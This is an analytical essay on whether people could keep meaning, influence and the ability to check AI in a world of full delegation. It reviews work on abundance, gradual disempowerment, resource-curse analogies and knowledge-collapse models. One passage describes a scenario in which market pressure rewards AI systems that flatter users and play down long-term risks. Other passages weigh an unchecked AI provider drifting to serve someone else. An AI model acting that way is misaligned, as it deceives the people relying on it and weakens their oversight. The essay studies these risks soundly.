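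Brain editing would also undermine the loss argument. If residents could learn hydraulics overnight, they would not lose their understanding for long, and premises 2 and 5 would fail. But they would also learn any mistake the AI had made about the aquifer, as pupils of an AI tutor would.

Bostrom sets "five rings of defence" against this redundancy, The Independent reports. Pleasure would survive and could become far more intense. Richness of experience would survive too, since people with enhanced minds could get more out of a landscape or quantum physics than anyone can now. People could still do absorbing things for their own sake. They could adopt artificial purposes, such as climbing Everest even though a machine could carry them up. They would also have purposes that come from their ties to other people, which Bostrom calls sociocultural entanglement. For example, a man may want a scarf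 his brother knitted for him even if a machine could knit a better one.

In his *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, Scott Alexander doubts that some of these would last. If a computer could work out from people's genes and training exactly how much they would lift, weightlifting would become a contest over who never missed a session. He also finds one artificial purpose gimmicky, in which someone pledges to be sad unless a second person climbs Everest, so that the climber has somebody to rescue. But he notes that most people today don't transform society either, and in Bostrom's world they could go on just getting by in constant bliss. He thinks Bostrom neglects politics as a source of meaning, since a solved world would still have disputes, such as whether to allow places where a climber who falls really dies. But politics gives people this purpose only if their decisions take effect, so it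 depends on the agency that matters under premise 4.

Hammerton's main complaint is that Bostrom doesn't settle the question of purpose. On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value, and people in a post-instrumental world could not meet that condition. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating the good might be enough, and offers a theory of meaning that supports this. Hammerton replies that Bostrom neither defends this theory against its rivals nor explains how to weigh a lack of meaning against a wealth of pleasure and beauty, so he can't show that the pleasure and beauty make up for the lack of meaning. A defender could answer that a solved world only has to be better than the present one, in which many people get little meaning or pleasure from their work. That is much easier to show, though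 it still requires some weighing of meaning against pleasure and beauty.

### The end of human discovery

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Harvey Lederman (2025) starts on the pessimists' side. He is a philosopher who grew up thinking of discoveries as the great prizes of life, and he worries that they are scarce. Nobody can be first to the South Pole again, and if AI finds everything first, nobody can live a life of discovery.

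He then argues himself out of this. If we learned that aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think Fleming's life any worse, because he still relieved the suffering. Lederman concludes that discoveries matter for what they bring about, including the discoverer's joy and the understanding itself. The example shows that being first matters little, but it doesn't fully cover AI. Fleming still found penicillin himself, and his patients needed him to, whereas neither is true of a researcher who receives a cure from an AI.

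Lederman accepts that working to meet other people's needs is good in itself, so its disappearance would be a real loss, but he denies that it would be a loss on balance. He says that most work is bad, and that it would be a strange narcissism to regret the end of disease because you can no longer be a hero. He thinks love, friendship, new art, chosen projects and shaping one's own character would more than make up for the loss.

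He still feels what he calls grief, and compares it to mourning the dying dialects of the Alpine valley where his wife's parents live. The dialects have words for every stage of preparing a chestnut, but young people no longer speak them. One can reasonably mourn the dialects without wanting to return to a time when people could not be sure of a meal.

Lederman's worry about understanding is harder to dismiss as nostalgia. He can't follow the details of the best work in science, but he grasps enough to feel part of a joint effort. He thinks he would have no such feeling about the work of machines whose thinking was as alien to him as ours is to a cockroach. People might still study what the machines had found, and he hopes they will come to value the "sport of understanding". Some understanding would then survive even if no one needed it, though he admits this prospect does little to console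 him. Like Bostrom, he says other goods would outweigh the loss but gives no way to measure either side.

### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in 1974 whether people would plug into a machine that gave them any experiences they wanted while their bodies floated in a tank. They might believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse, because they want to actually do things, be a certain kind of person, and have contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. If he is right, a life can feel perfect and still lack something, so being happy in a rich, automated world doesn't prove that people are living well.

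Defenders respond to the thought experiment by reversing it. Suppose someone learns that the machine produces their present life and that they may leave it for an unknown life outside. Many people who would refuse to plug in might also refuse to unplug, which suggests that their reluctance is partly attachment to the life they know. Danaher goes further and argues that much of what people call virtual is real. For example, two people who play chess online are playing a real game that either can lose.

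The better reply is that the abundance argument doesn't depend on Nozick's experience machine. The town's residents have real friends, real gardens and clean water, and nobody is deceiving them about any of it. His objection defeats the view that only feelings matter, which neither Lederman nor Suits holds. It still applies, however, to the council, whose members debate the aquifer, vote, and go home feeling that they have governed. If they would have approved any plan the AI put forward, they weren't actually governing.

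### Too much meaning

Cowen expects people to have more purpose than they can cope with, because strong AI will require them to rebuild every human institution, from think tanks to governments. He predicts they will be "drenched in meaning". He expects the change to take more than a year or two, but less than the forty years the United States took to distribute electricity well. Meanwhile, AI makes people busier, because those who learn to use it early gain an advantage, even in jobs like training horses. He doesn't assume the rebuilding will go well, and he admires almost any building in Buffalo, New York, from before 1940 but thinks the later ones are horrible.

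This claim is about the transition. Cowen allows that people may end up playing the flute and petting sheep in some very distant future, which is the period the abundance argument has to cover. He also expects people to keep gathering data, running experiments and arguing about which institutions have legitimate authority. He expects AI to be better at arguing about legitimacy but doubts that people will let it take over. In effect, he rejects premise 1, that people will delegate nearly everything. If rebuilding institutions gives life meaning because the results depend on people, his talk supports premise 4.

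### The premise about supply

The defense of abundance doesn't answer the loss argument's other conclusion, that the town is unsafe. Even if people who love, play, study and climb mountains don't lead worse lives for having nothing necessary to do, the town still doesn't know whether the aquifer plan is sound, and those pleasant lives depend on the water supply.

The writers mostly assume that things go well. Bostrom asks readers to suppose that people develop superintelligence safely and "govern it well". In a comment under his essay, Lederman explains that he was addressing the best case, and that how to distribute the gains is a more important practical question. Keynes assumed no important wars and no important increase in population. These assumptions are reasonable when asking what makes a life good, because they remove distractions. But they can't help show that full delegation is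 safe, because they already assume safety.

Whether leisure is enough therefore also depends on whether the provider of the abundance is reliable and whether people can check it. The provider is the AI together with whoever controls it, and it is reliable if it stays competent and benevolent without supervision.

| | People can check and correct the provider | People can't check the provider |
|---|---|---|
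| The provider is reliable | The water stays clean and residents have good grounds for confidence. Leisure may be enough. | The water stays clean, but residents are relying on luck or on the provider's word. Leisure may still be enough for a good life. |
| The provider is unreliable | Residents catch faults and repair or replace the system. They give up some leisure to do it. | Faults build up unseen, or the provider starts serving someone else. Residents lose the abundance and the leisure with it. |

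Residents who can't check the provider don't know whether it is reliable. Until something fails, life is just as pleasant with an unreliable provider as with a reliable one, so their contentment is no evidence of reliability. A good record is some evidence, but weaker than it seems. If the chance of a disastrous failure were 5% a year, a town would still have about one chance in five of going thirty years without one ($0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$). Other towns' records would help, unless they all use the same AI and share its faults.

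Defenders might say that checking costs more than it is worth. Let $p$ be the chance of a disastrous failure over a generation, $d$ the share of such failures that human checkers would catch in time, $L$ what the town would lose, and $c$ the cost of keeping the checkers. Checking is worthwhile when $pdL > c$. If $p$ is 1% and $d$ is one half, the town should be willing to spend up to 0.5% of everything it stands to lose. So someone who favours giving up checking has to argue that failure is extremely unlikely or that people would hardly ever catch it. The second claim is more troubling. If the AI is so far beyond human understanding that checkers would catch nothing, residents may as well enjoy themselves, but giving up checking would only save them the cost of a safeguard that didn't work, without making them any safer.

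People could also make the supply secure once and then stop monitoring it, just as they cross bridges without inspecting them. That could work if neither the system nor the town's river ever changed. Otherwise, somebody has to notice when the original assurance no longer holds.

Jacobin's *We Need to Move Beyond Robot Doomerism* (2026) argues that an automated society is consistent with the good life if states and worker-owned enterprises use the technology for public ends, and that securing democratic control is a task for people. The value of leisure can't settle the political question of whether people could keep that control once nobody needed their labour. But control would not have to take up everyone's free time. In a town of 10,000 adults, Bertrand Russell's 1% would be a hundred people with time to study the water system. They would also need access to the plant, practice at running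 it, and the authority to stop a plan they thought was wrong.

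## Whether people would keep influence once their work is not needed

Residents with time to study the water system can stop a bad plan only if the people who run the town keep listening to them. A council now has practical reasons to listen, because residents pay the taxes, staff the plant and can walk out. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that most of these reasons would disappear if AI did the work, even if nobody seized power and every AI system did what its operator asked. They use "disempowered" to mean no longer able to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. They later made the same case to machine-learning researchers in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

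This argument could succeed even if premise 2 failed and people went on understanding everything. Suppose every resident had a degree in hydrology and could see that the aquifer plan was a mistake. If the council needed nothing from them, it could still ignore them, however well they explained the mistake. The argument does need premise 1, because people keep some leverage as long as anybody needs their work. It also needs premise 5, because people could tolerate a loss of influence that they could easily reverse.

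### Why institutions serve people now

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and states give people roughly what they want, though neither completely nor always justly. People bring some of this about deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the paper calls this explicit alignment. The rest is implicit, because an institution that runs on human labour and thought has to keep people alive, fairly healthy and willing to cooperate, whether or not anyone in charge cares about them. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this implicit influence because they have never seen a society without it. For the same reason, nobody can measure how much it contributes.

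People do most of the producing and most of the buying in the economy. Pay for labour has stayed near 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Consumers have money mainly because they are paid to work. If AI did that work, people would have less deliberate control over firms. A strike wouldn't hurt an employer who could replace the strikers with AI, and an industry that decent people refuse to join could use AI instead. Their implicit influence as customers would weaken too, because firms make what their customers want and people would do a shrinking share of the buying.

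Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may get richer while controlling less and less of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI operations outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to afford necessities. The abundance argument is compatible with the first outcome but not the second, because people would lose the abundance.

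The paper treats culture as ideas and customs competing for followers. A belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited how harmful a culture could become. If AI systems could write, spread and respond to ideas, a harmful ideology might no longer need human followers. People also guide culture on purpose, through teaching, criticism and decisions about what to publish, but this would count for less if AI produced most of what everyone read and watched. The paper compares this situation to that of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many of their artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but their cultures remain marginal in the states where they live.

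Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that people would lose their influence over culture. He argues that if people still have the money, they decide what sells. He also expects that people harmed by addictive content will visibly do badly, and that others will copy those who are flourishing. This is a fair point about entertainment, but it takes people's tastes as given. Much of what people want comes from the culture around them, so whoever produces that culture has some influence over what people will pay for.

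States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues attribute mass schooling and wider political rights partly to this need. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse orders. AI could replace the tax base, the police and the officials, and help a government predict protests and stop them early. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo (2026) expects the same result, with people keeping their votes and formal authority after actual power has moved elsewhere. Sahoo argues that this happens because institutions come to see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and sensibly remove it.

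### From falling wages to benefits that depend on goodwill

Wages would fall as a share of income only if AI replaced human thinking instead of assisting it. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, show this with a model in which machines, including computers and robots, need cognitive input $S$ to produce anything. That input combines human work $H$ with AI work $A$:

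$$S = (\beta H^{\omega} + (1-\beta) A^{\omega})^{1/\omega}$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight on human work, and $\omega$ describes how easily AI can replace it. Cognitive work requires both people and AI if $\omega$ is negative, but AI can do it alone if $\omega$ is between 0 and 1. When pay follows contribution, people receive a share $\beta H^{\omega}/S^{\omega}$ of the income from cognitive work.

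Suppose $\beta$ is one half, so that people and AI split the income equally when they do equal amounts of work, and AI work then grows to 100 times human work. People's share rises to 91% if $\omega$ is −0.5, because human work has become the scarce input, but falls to 9% if $\omega$ is 0.5. Premise 1 amounts to a prediction that $\omega$ will turn positive for nearly all cognitive work.

Growiec and colleagues expect income would then go mostly to the owners of computers and robots, which would be the slowest-growing input that production still needs. Ownership is already concentrated. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, US income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and public stock holdings more than 0.9.

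A hypothetical country has a national income of $1,000 billion, of which 60% is wages. It taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 15%, so it collects $180 billion from workers and $60 billion from owners of capital. A generation later, AI has quadrupled national income, but wages have fallen to 10% of it. At the same tax rates, the government now collects $120 billion from workers and $540 billion from owners, chiefly firms that run AI.

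Revenue has nearly tripled, so the government can pay everyone a generous benefit, and voters may be better off than ever. But a general strike, which once would have stopped almost everything, now threatens less than a fifth of revenue. A few firms could do far more damage by moving their data centres abroad, so the government has good reason to keep them happy. Schools and clinics used to pay for themselves in part, because educated and healthy people earned more and paid more tax, but now they are only a cost. When a rival state starts building data centres faster, the finance minister can cut the benefit to keep up without losing any revenue.

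At that point, only votes and law protect the benefit. They may well be enough, and voters could still remove the minister. But they would have to do it without the strikes, tax revolts and reluctant soldiers that have often helped voters get their way.

Growiec and colleagues' model can't predict whether the benefit would last, because it takes a government's tax rates and transfers as given. It shows which policies would reduce inequality if governments adopted them. The most promising are universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in the machines, and a basic income funded by taxes on capital. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) addresses the political problem, urging governments to pass taxes on AI use now, while they still have an incentive to.

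### How one loss could speed up another

Institutions can restrain one another, as when a state regulates firms or public opinion restrains a state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can just as easily influence one another in harmful ways. For decades the tobacco industry used its profits to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking. An AI industry that earned most of a country's income could do this on a larger scale, and the laws it won would make it even richer.

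Using one institution to repair another can move a problem instead of solving it. A basic income, for example, makes up for lost wages, but it leaves people dependent on the state just as the state stops depending on them. A government that tries to protect people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control over the government would make it more responsive to them, but also to whatever is shaping their opinions.

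Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story contains only feedback that makes things worse. The people in it slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas in history people have organized, fought and changed how societies used a technology. Jedlička adds that people act on their expectations, much as depositors who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of losing influence could therefore cause political upheaval long before AI could take that influence away.

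This is a serious gap in the paper, which gives general reasons why resistance would be hard but doesn't work through a case in which people resist. Still, opposition can fail, and its chances depend partly on what opponents can withhold, so Jedlička's upheaval would have to come while employers and governments still needed people.

### What oil states suggest

The closest real example is a state that lives on oil revenue. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that governments and large firms look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten their power. A government with oil revenue needs people's money less. Political scientists call such countries rentier states, and call the tendency of resource-rich countries towards slow growth and poverty the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect powerful institutions that earn their income from AI to lose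 interest in people in the same way. For example, parents might still want human teachers, but nobody with money would have a reason to fund the schools.

Their own evidence is mixed. They quote the researchers Eibl and Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each country earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the money. The token-tax paper wrongly lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

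Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers built a welfare state because they faced credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would protect anyone from an AI-rich autocrat, who could detect a revolt early and put it down with drones. They add that a ruler who gives benefits out of fear can take them back once the fear has passed.

Norway avoided the resource curse in another way. It gets about 30% of state revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a public fund. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2011) describe it as the usual example of a country that combined great resource wealth with high growth and low inequality. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and a critical press. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering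 oil but that those with strong democracies avoided the damage. Most published studies of the political effects of resource wealth find a curse, but some credible studies find no effect, an effect only in certain places or periods, or a benefit.

The analogy therefore suggests that what happens to people who aren't needed depends heavily on the institutions they have when the money arrives. It doesn't support the broader claim that they get nothing. This is encouraging for established democracies, but much less so for other countries.

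The comparison with oil states could be too encouraging, because oil states still need people. Norway's government depends on human officials, soldiers and workers, and most of its revenue doesn't come from oil. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to invest in their people before it does, as Saudi Arabia is now trying to do. Drago and Laine argue that AI would remove both protections.

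### Living off what people own

Davidson's main economic objection is that people can lose their wages without losing their influence. By default, humans own the computers and robots. If AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to these human owners. If they do, competition between easily copied AIs might push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. People who know nothing about investing could have an AI do it for them. Davidson concludes that there would probably be great inequality between people, but humanity as a whole would still be in charge.

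Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues against relying on ownership to keep influence. He grants that humanity might start out owning all the capital and live off the returns. But he points out that the landed aristocracy also started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position, then lost power to entrepreneurs because the new wealth came from things it didn't own. The comparison is limited because those entrepreneurs had their own interests, while an AI that invested loyally for its owner would not. Still, the owners who kept up with new sources of wealth would be disproportionately the rich. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, report the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest US university endowments earned the highest returns from 1980 to 2010, apparently because they could afford better managers.

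Ownership also depends on a state that enforces it. This is already true, but a worker who loses their savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses a pension may have nothing. If everyone relied on income they couldn't replace by working, a single change in the law could do much more harm.

Legal ownership doesn't guarantee control, either. British tax officials collect revenue in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. Defenders of the argument use this example to suggest that people could still legally own AI companies but have little control over them. But English kings knew they were losing control of revenue. Parliament fought a civil war against one and drove out another, which looks more like an open struggle than a gradual drift.

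### Advisers that take people's side

Davidson also thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to competent, well-intentioned AI, because politicians are often selfish and badly informed. If everyone had an AI that understood politics and represented their interests, many of the problems of overseeing an automated government might be fixable. Kulveit and colleagues list such AI representatives among their possible remedies, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much these representatives would help.

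Advisers would help most while votes still counted. They could explain the aquifer plan, find other residents with the same objection and warn everyone that the benefit was at risk. They would do less for people with no bargaining power, because good advice can't replace the ability to strike. They might also be outmatched, since a resident's adviser might run on a modest subsidy while the water company could set thousands of more capable systems to work on the same dispute.

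The disagreement depends partly on whom the AI serves. Davidson finds it hard to see how the presidents and chief executives who control the most capable systems could lose power if those systems were honest with them. Defenders of the argument reply that a government's AI would probably serve the institution, and that its leaders might end up approving whatever the AI recommended. If the AI served the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship. Davidson thinks a future where a few people hold power or misaligned AI causes a catastrophe is about ten times as likely as one where aligned AI leaves everyone powerless. Which of these happens makes little difference to premise 4, because townspeople who can't change anything have lost their agency whether an AI or a handful of executives holds the power.

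Davidson's attempt at the strongest version of the argument drops the assumption that the AI is good. In this scenario, about twenty companies build leading AI models, and hundreds more adapt them for sale. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks. People who insist on honest AI hand over less to it, so they gradually lose ground to people who don't. Davidson found the scenario more convincing than expected. It doesn't require anyone to design an AI that seeks power.

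### Rights that outlast usefulness

Rich countries educate children and support pensioners, though both groups do little paid work. The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues more generally that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. On this view, rights that began because rulers needed people could persist because people now believe in them.

Children and pensioners are weaker examples than they look, because children will become workers, and pensioners vote and have working relatives. People with severe lifelong disabilities are a better test. Many will never produce as much as their care costs, and a number of countries support them anyway, though often badly. This shows that a society can care for people whose work it doesn't need. But most of the people who fund that care and vote for it do work the economy needs, so the case can't show what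 would happen if the economy needed nobody's work.

Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions have great inertia, but think that incentives prevail in the long run. They borrow an example from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 study of competition between states. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could arm itself with it, and that elite ruled. Iron made it possible to arm whole populations, after which power spread and inequality fell. They answer the abundance argument similarly, saying that abundance may soften competition between states but has never ended it, and that neither competition nor greed has a natural stopping point. However, the changes that followed bronze and iron took centuries, so they are little evidence of whether a constitution could protect people for fifty years, which might be long enough to build sturdier protections.

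### Whether people could act in time

Davidson challenges premise 5 directly, arguing that a gradual problem gives people time. As the problem developed, they would understand it better than anyone can now, have powerful AI to help, and have more reason to fix it as it got worse. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the process would weaken the institutions people use to correct mistakes. They add that limits on AI would cost money, so a country that adopted them alone might fall behind its rivals. They concede that nobody, themselves included, has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the problem.

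Both could be right about different stages. People would have the leverage to act early on, when there is less evidence that they need to, and would lose leverage as the evidence grew. The danger depends on whether the evidence becomes clear before the leverage is gone, which no one has estimated. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the breakdown of democratic institutions as unlikely but very bad, and accepts that AI might instead bring abundance with unprecedented freedom.

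Some warning signs are measurable. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Drago and Laine would watch where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, while oil supplied about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If the OECD figure began rising towards the Saudi one, voters would have a reason to write their benefits and their share of ownership into law while governments still relied on them for most of their other revenue.

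## Economic models of lost knowledge and lost ability to check

Voters who still have leverage also need a way to tell a good plan from a bad one, either by judging it themselves or by asking someone who can. Four mathematical models published in 2026 address whether that ability would last. In these models, people and firms use AI because it helps them, and knowledge or skill declines as a side effect. This helps the case for premise 2, because defenders of the loss argument don't have to assume that people are lazy, deceived or foolish. How far the decline would go depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

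### Knowledge as a by-product of effort

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) distinguishes general knowledge, which is useful to everyone in a field, from context-specific knowledge, which concerns one case. In the town, the chemistry of lead pipes is general knowledge, and the condition of the pipes under Mill Street is context-specific. An engineer who investigates a bad reading on Mill Street learns mostly about Mill Street, but also learns a little about lead pipes that engineers elsewhere can use. The engineer does the work to fix Mill Street, and the benefit to other towns doesn't affect that decision. Economists call such a benefit an externality.

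If an AI recommends the right dose for Mill Street, there is no reason to investigate, and the general lesson is lost too. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, gives an example from software. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug benefits mainly from fixing their own system, but writing up the solution on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, mostly helps other people.

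The model turns this into a guessing game. In each period, everyone guesses two numbers, one that is the same for the whole community and one that is personal. A guess is good enough if it lands within 1 of the truth. Precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error, measures how much a person knows. A precision of 1 gives a 68% chance of a good guess, 4 gives 95% and 9 gives 99.7%, so each improvement adds less than the one before. A person's expected payoff is

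$$U = \Delta_G P(X) + \Delta_X P(X)P(Y) - \frac{e^{\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

$X$ is the precision of general knowledge, $Y$ is the precision of context-specific knowledge (what the person knows about their own case), and $P$ is the chance that a guess of a given precision is good enough. $\Delta_G$ is the value of general knowledge alone, and $\Delta_X$ is the extra value of having both kinds. The last term is the cost of effort $e$, which rises more steeply when $\alpha$ is larger. Context-specific knowledge has no term of its own because Acemoglu and colleagues assume it is worthless by itself. Their example is a doctor who observes a patient's symptoms but doesn't understand the disease.

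Knowledge of one's own case comes from three sources:

$$Y = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} + \lambda_I e + \tau$$

These are what the person could have guessed anyway, what their own effort adds, and the accuracy $\tau$ of the AI's advice. Because effort and advice add to the same total, and each addition to that total is worth less than the last, better advice makes effort less rewarding. More general knowledge makes effort more rewarding, since $P(X)$ multiplies $P(Y)$. People increase their effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains them:

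$$\Delta_X P(X)\,\lambda_I\,P'(Y) = e^{\alpha-1}$$

General knowledge then changes from one period to the next according to

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + \lambda_G E_t} + \Sigma^2$$

where $E_t$ is the total effort of everyone who shares the knowledge, $\lambda_G$ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields, and $\Sigma^2$ is how fast the world changes. New diseases appear, for example, and old treatments stop working. Suppose $\Sigma^2$ is 0.1. If nobody makes any effort, a stock of 5 falls to 3.3 in one period. Keeping it at 5 takes 5 units of new knowledge per period, while keeping a stock of 1 takes only 0.11. No amount of effort can raise the stock above 10, because the world moves on.

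### When the stock runs down to zero

As general knowledge shrinks, it takes less effort to maintain, but people also have less incentive to make that effort. The knowledge recovers only if the effort required falls faster than the incentive.

The answer depends on the elasticity of effort, $\varepsilon = 1/(\alpha-1)$, which measures how strongly people respond to the reward for learning. With an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about a third. When the stock of knowledge is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to $X^2$, and the effort people choose is proportional to $X^{\varepsilon/2}$. As the stock shrinks, chosen effort therefore falls faster than needed effort if the elasticity is above 4, and more slowly if it is below 4. For example, if a community that is just managing to maintain a small stock loses half of it, maintaining the rest takes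 a quarter of the former effort. With an elasticity of 2, people still make half their former effort, so knowledge grows back, but with an elasticity of 6 they make only an eighth, and knowledge keeps shrinking.

| Elasticity of effort | Accuracy of AI advice | General knowledge in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Any level short of perfect | Settles at a single positive level, which is lower when the AI is better |
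| Above 4 | Below a threshold | Stays high if it starts above a tipping point, and otherwise drains to zero |
| Above 4 | Above the threshold | Drains to zero from any starting point |

In the middle row there are three steady states, levels at which the stock stays the same from one period to the next. Zero and the high level are stable, but the tipping point between them is unstable because any small disturbance sends the stock up or down from there. Better AI raises the tipping point and lowers the high level until the two meet at the threshold. The high level is still well above zero when they meet, so the long-run stock drops suddenly. A society that watched only the earlier gentle decline might not expect this drop.

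An elasticity below 4 rules out this trap, but effort and general knowledge still fall towards zero as the AI's advice approaches perfection.

### Why better advice can leave people worse off

Suppose a task succeeds only if both guesses are good enough, and take some invented numbers. Before AI, the general precision is 4 and the personal precision is 1, so people succeed 95% × 68% ≈ 65% of the time. AI advice raises the personal precision to 4, and success rises to 91%. Then people stop investigating, and over the following generations the general precision falls to 0.25, which gives a 38% chance of a good general guess. Success falls to 37%, below the 65% before AI. Improving the advice again, to a precision of 9, would raise success only to 38%.

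Acemoglu and colleagues split the effect of a small improvement in accuracy into two parts:

$$\frac{dU}{d\tau} = \Delta_X P(X)P'(Y) + \frac{dP(X)}{d\tau}\left(\Delta_G + \Delta_X P(Y)\right)$$

The first part is the gain from better advice, which shrinks as the advice approaches perfection. The second is negative because better advice lowers the long-run stock of general knowledge, and each further loss does more harm when little is left. Under a mild condition on how much people know beforehand, welfare rises with accuracy up to a single best level of accuracy and then falls. If there is a collapse threshold, the best level is below it.

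No individual could fix this by behaving differently. Someone who refused the AI's advice would make worse decisions, and their extra effort would add almost nothing to the shared stock of knowledge.

Pooling knowledge has the opposite effect. If more people share what they learn, the same effort informs more of them, and the larger stock of knowledge makes further effort worthwhile. Pooling therefore raises general knowledge, effort, welfare and the AI accuracy at which collapse begins. But in very large communities, that threshold rises only with the logarithm of their size. With an elasticity of 5, having ten times as many people share knowledge raises it by only about 0.9 units of precision, so a modest improvement in AI could cancel the gain.

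AI might also improve pooling, for instance by finding and combining what scattered people have learned. Acemoglu and colleagues show that general knowledge still vanishes as AI's accuracy rises unless this effect is strong. With an elasticity of 5, each extra unit of accuracy would have to make the community effectively about twelve times as large to prevent that loss.

### Whether AI could refill the stock

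The basic model assumes that only people produce general knowledge. In an extension, AI adds a fixed amount $s$ in each period through what the paper calls synthetic data, which AI generates without human learning or experiment:

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + \lambda_G E_t + s} + \Sigma^2$$

The stock can no longer fall to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that their main results survive as long as synthetic data can't fully replace what people produce, because better advice still reduces effort and general knowledge. This is true, but the size of the loss depends on $s$. With $\Sigma^2$ at 0.1 as before and no human effort, an $s$ of 1 would sustain a stock of 2.7 out of a possible 10, while an $s$ of 100 would sustain 9.2, so people's contribution would hardly matter.

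According to the paper, synthetic data should work best where a machine can check the result, as in games and formal proofs. The AI-written proofs of 2026 suggest that $s$ is already large in parts of mathematics. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) regard the assumption that AI adds nothing as the model's most vulnerable one, and give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists. They also point out that AI can help people share more of what they learn, as when a doctor uses it to turn a difficult case into a publishable report.

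Refilling the stock would solve the economic problem but might not solve the one in premise 2. In the model, $X$ measures how good a guess people can make from public information, which every generation inherits without effort. It doesn't measure whether anyone understands why the guess is good. The townspeople could look up an excellent AI-written manual on lead pipes and still be unable to tell when it didn't apply to them.

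The model also describes people who still make their own decisions. It assumes that good advice is useless to someone without general knowledge, which makes sense for a doctor but not for a water system in which the AI sets the dose itself. In the equations, the AI's accuracy stays the same when people know less, so an AI acting alone would keep working well. The equations therefore omit a link between human knowledge and the AI's accuracy, although Acemoglu and colleagues say that AI relies on what people discover, and Kallel and El Louadi treat an eventual decline in the quality of the AI's advice as the theory's most distinctive prediction. This makes the model better evidence about partial delegation than about the world of premise 1, where people have handed over the decisions too.

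### Grandmothers, licences and curiosity

Everyone in the model lives for one period and learns only for the private reward. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that real populations contain several generations at once, and that some older people devote themselves mainly to passing on what they know. Robbins cites anthropological research that in every human population studied, about a third of adult women are past childbearing age and still economically productive. These women provide for their dependants, and accurate AI advice doesn't remove their motive to do so.

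In the equations, such people would add a constant amount to the stock, just as synthetic data does, so knowledge could not fall to zero. Even a small amount would help, because a small stock takes little to maintain. With $\Sigma^2$ at 0.1, an inflow of 0.1 per period would hold the stock at about 0.95, enough for a good general guess two times in three. A stock of 5 would raise that to 97%. So Robbins is right that a few dedicated experts would prevent total collapse, but knowledge could still fall a long way. It is also unclear who would replace these experts, because their judgement comes from decades of work. If beginners stop doing that work now, there may be nobody with that experience in forty years.

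Kallel and El Louadi say the model leaves out other reasons that doctors, lawyers and engineers keep learning, such as licences, liability, reputation and the satisfaction of doing the job well. Acemoglu and colleagues partly accept this, saying that required years of medical training make effort less elastic. The disagreement is mostly about how much of the economy resembles medicine. Kallel and El Louadi expect elasticity to be high where people learn only to get a task done and nobody monitors them, and they call this elasticity the "unmeasured linchpin" of the theory. Licensing also protects learning only while the profession exists, so it would not help if the town no longer employed engineers.

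They also point out that people have feared cognitive decline before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make learners forgetful, and calculators did not replace mathematicians. These precedents are a weak reason to be sceptical of the current fear because, as Kallel and El Louadi themselves note, earlier tools stored or spread the results of reasoning, while AI can do the reasoning.

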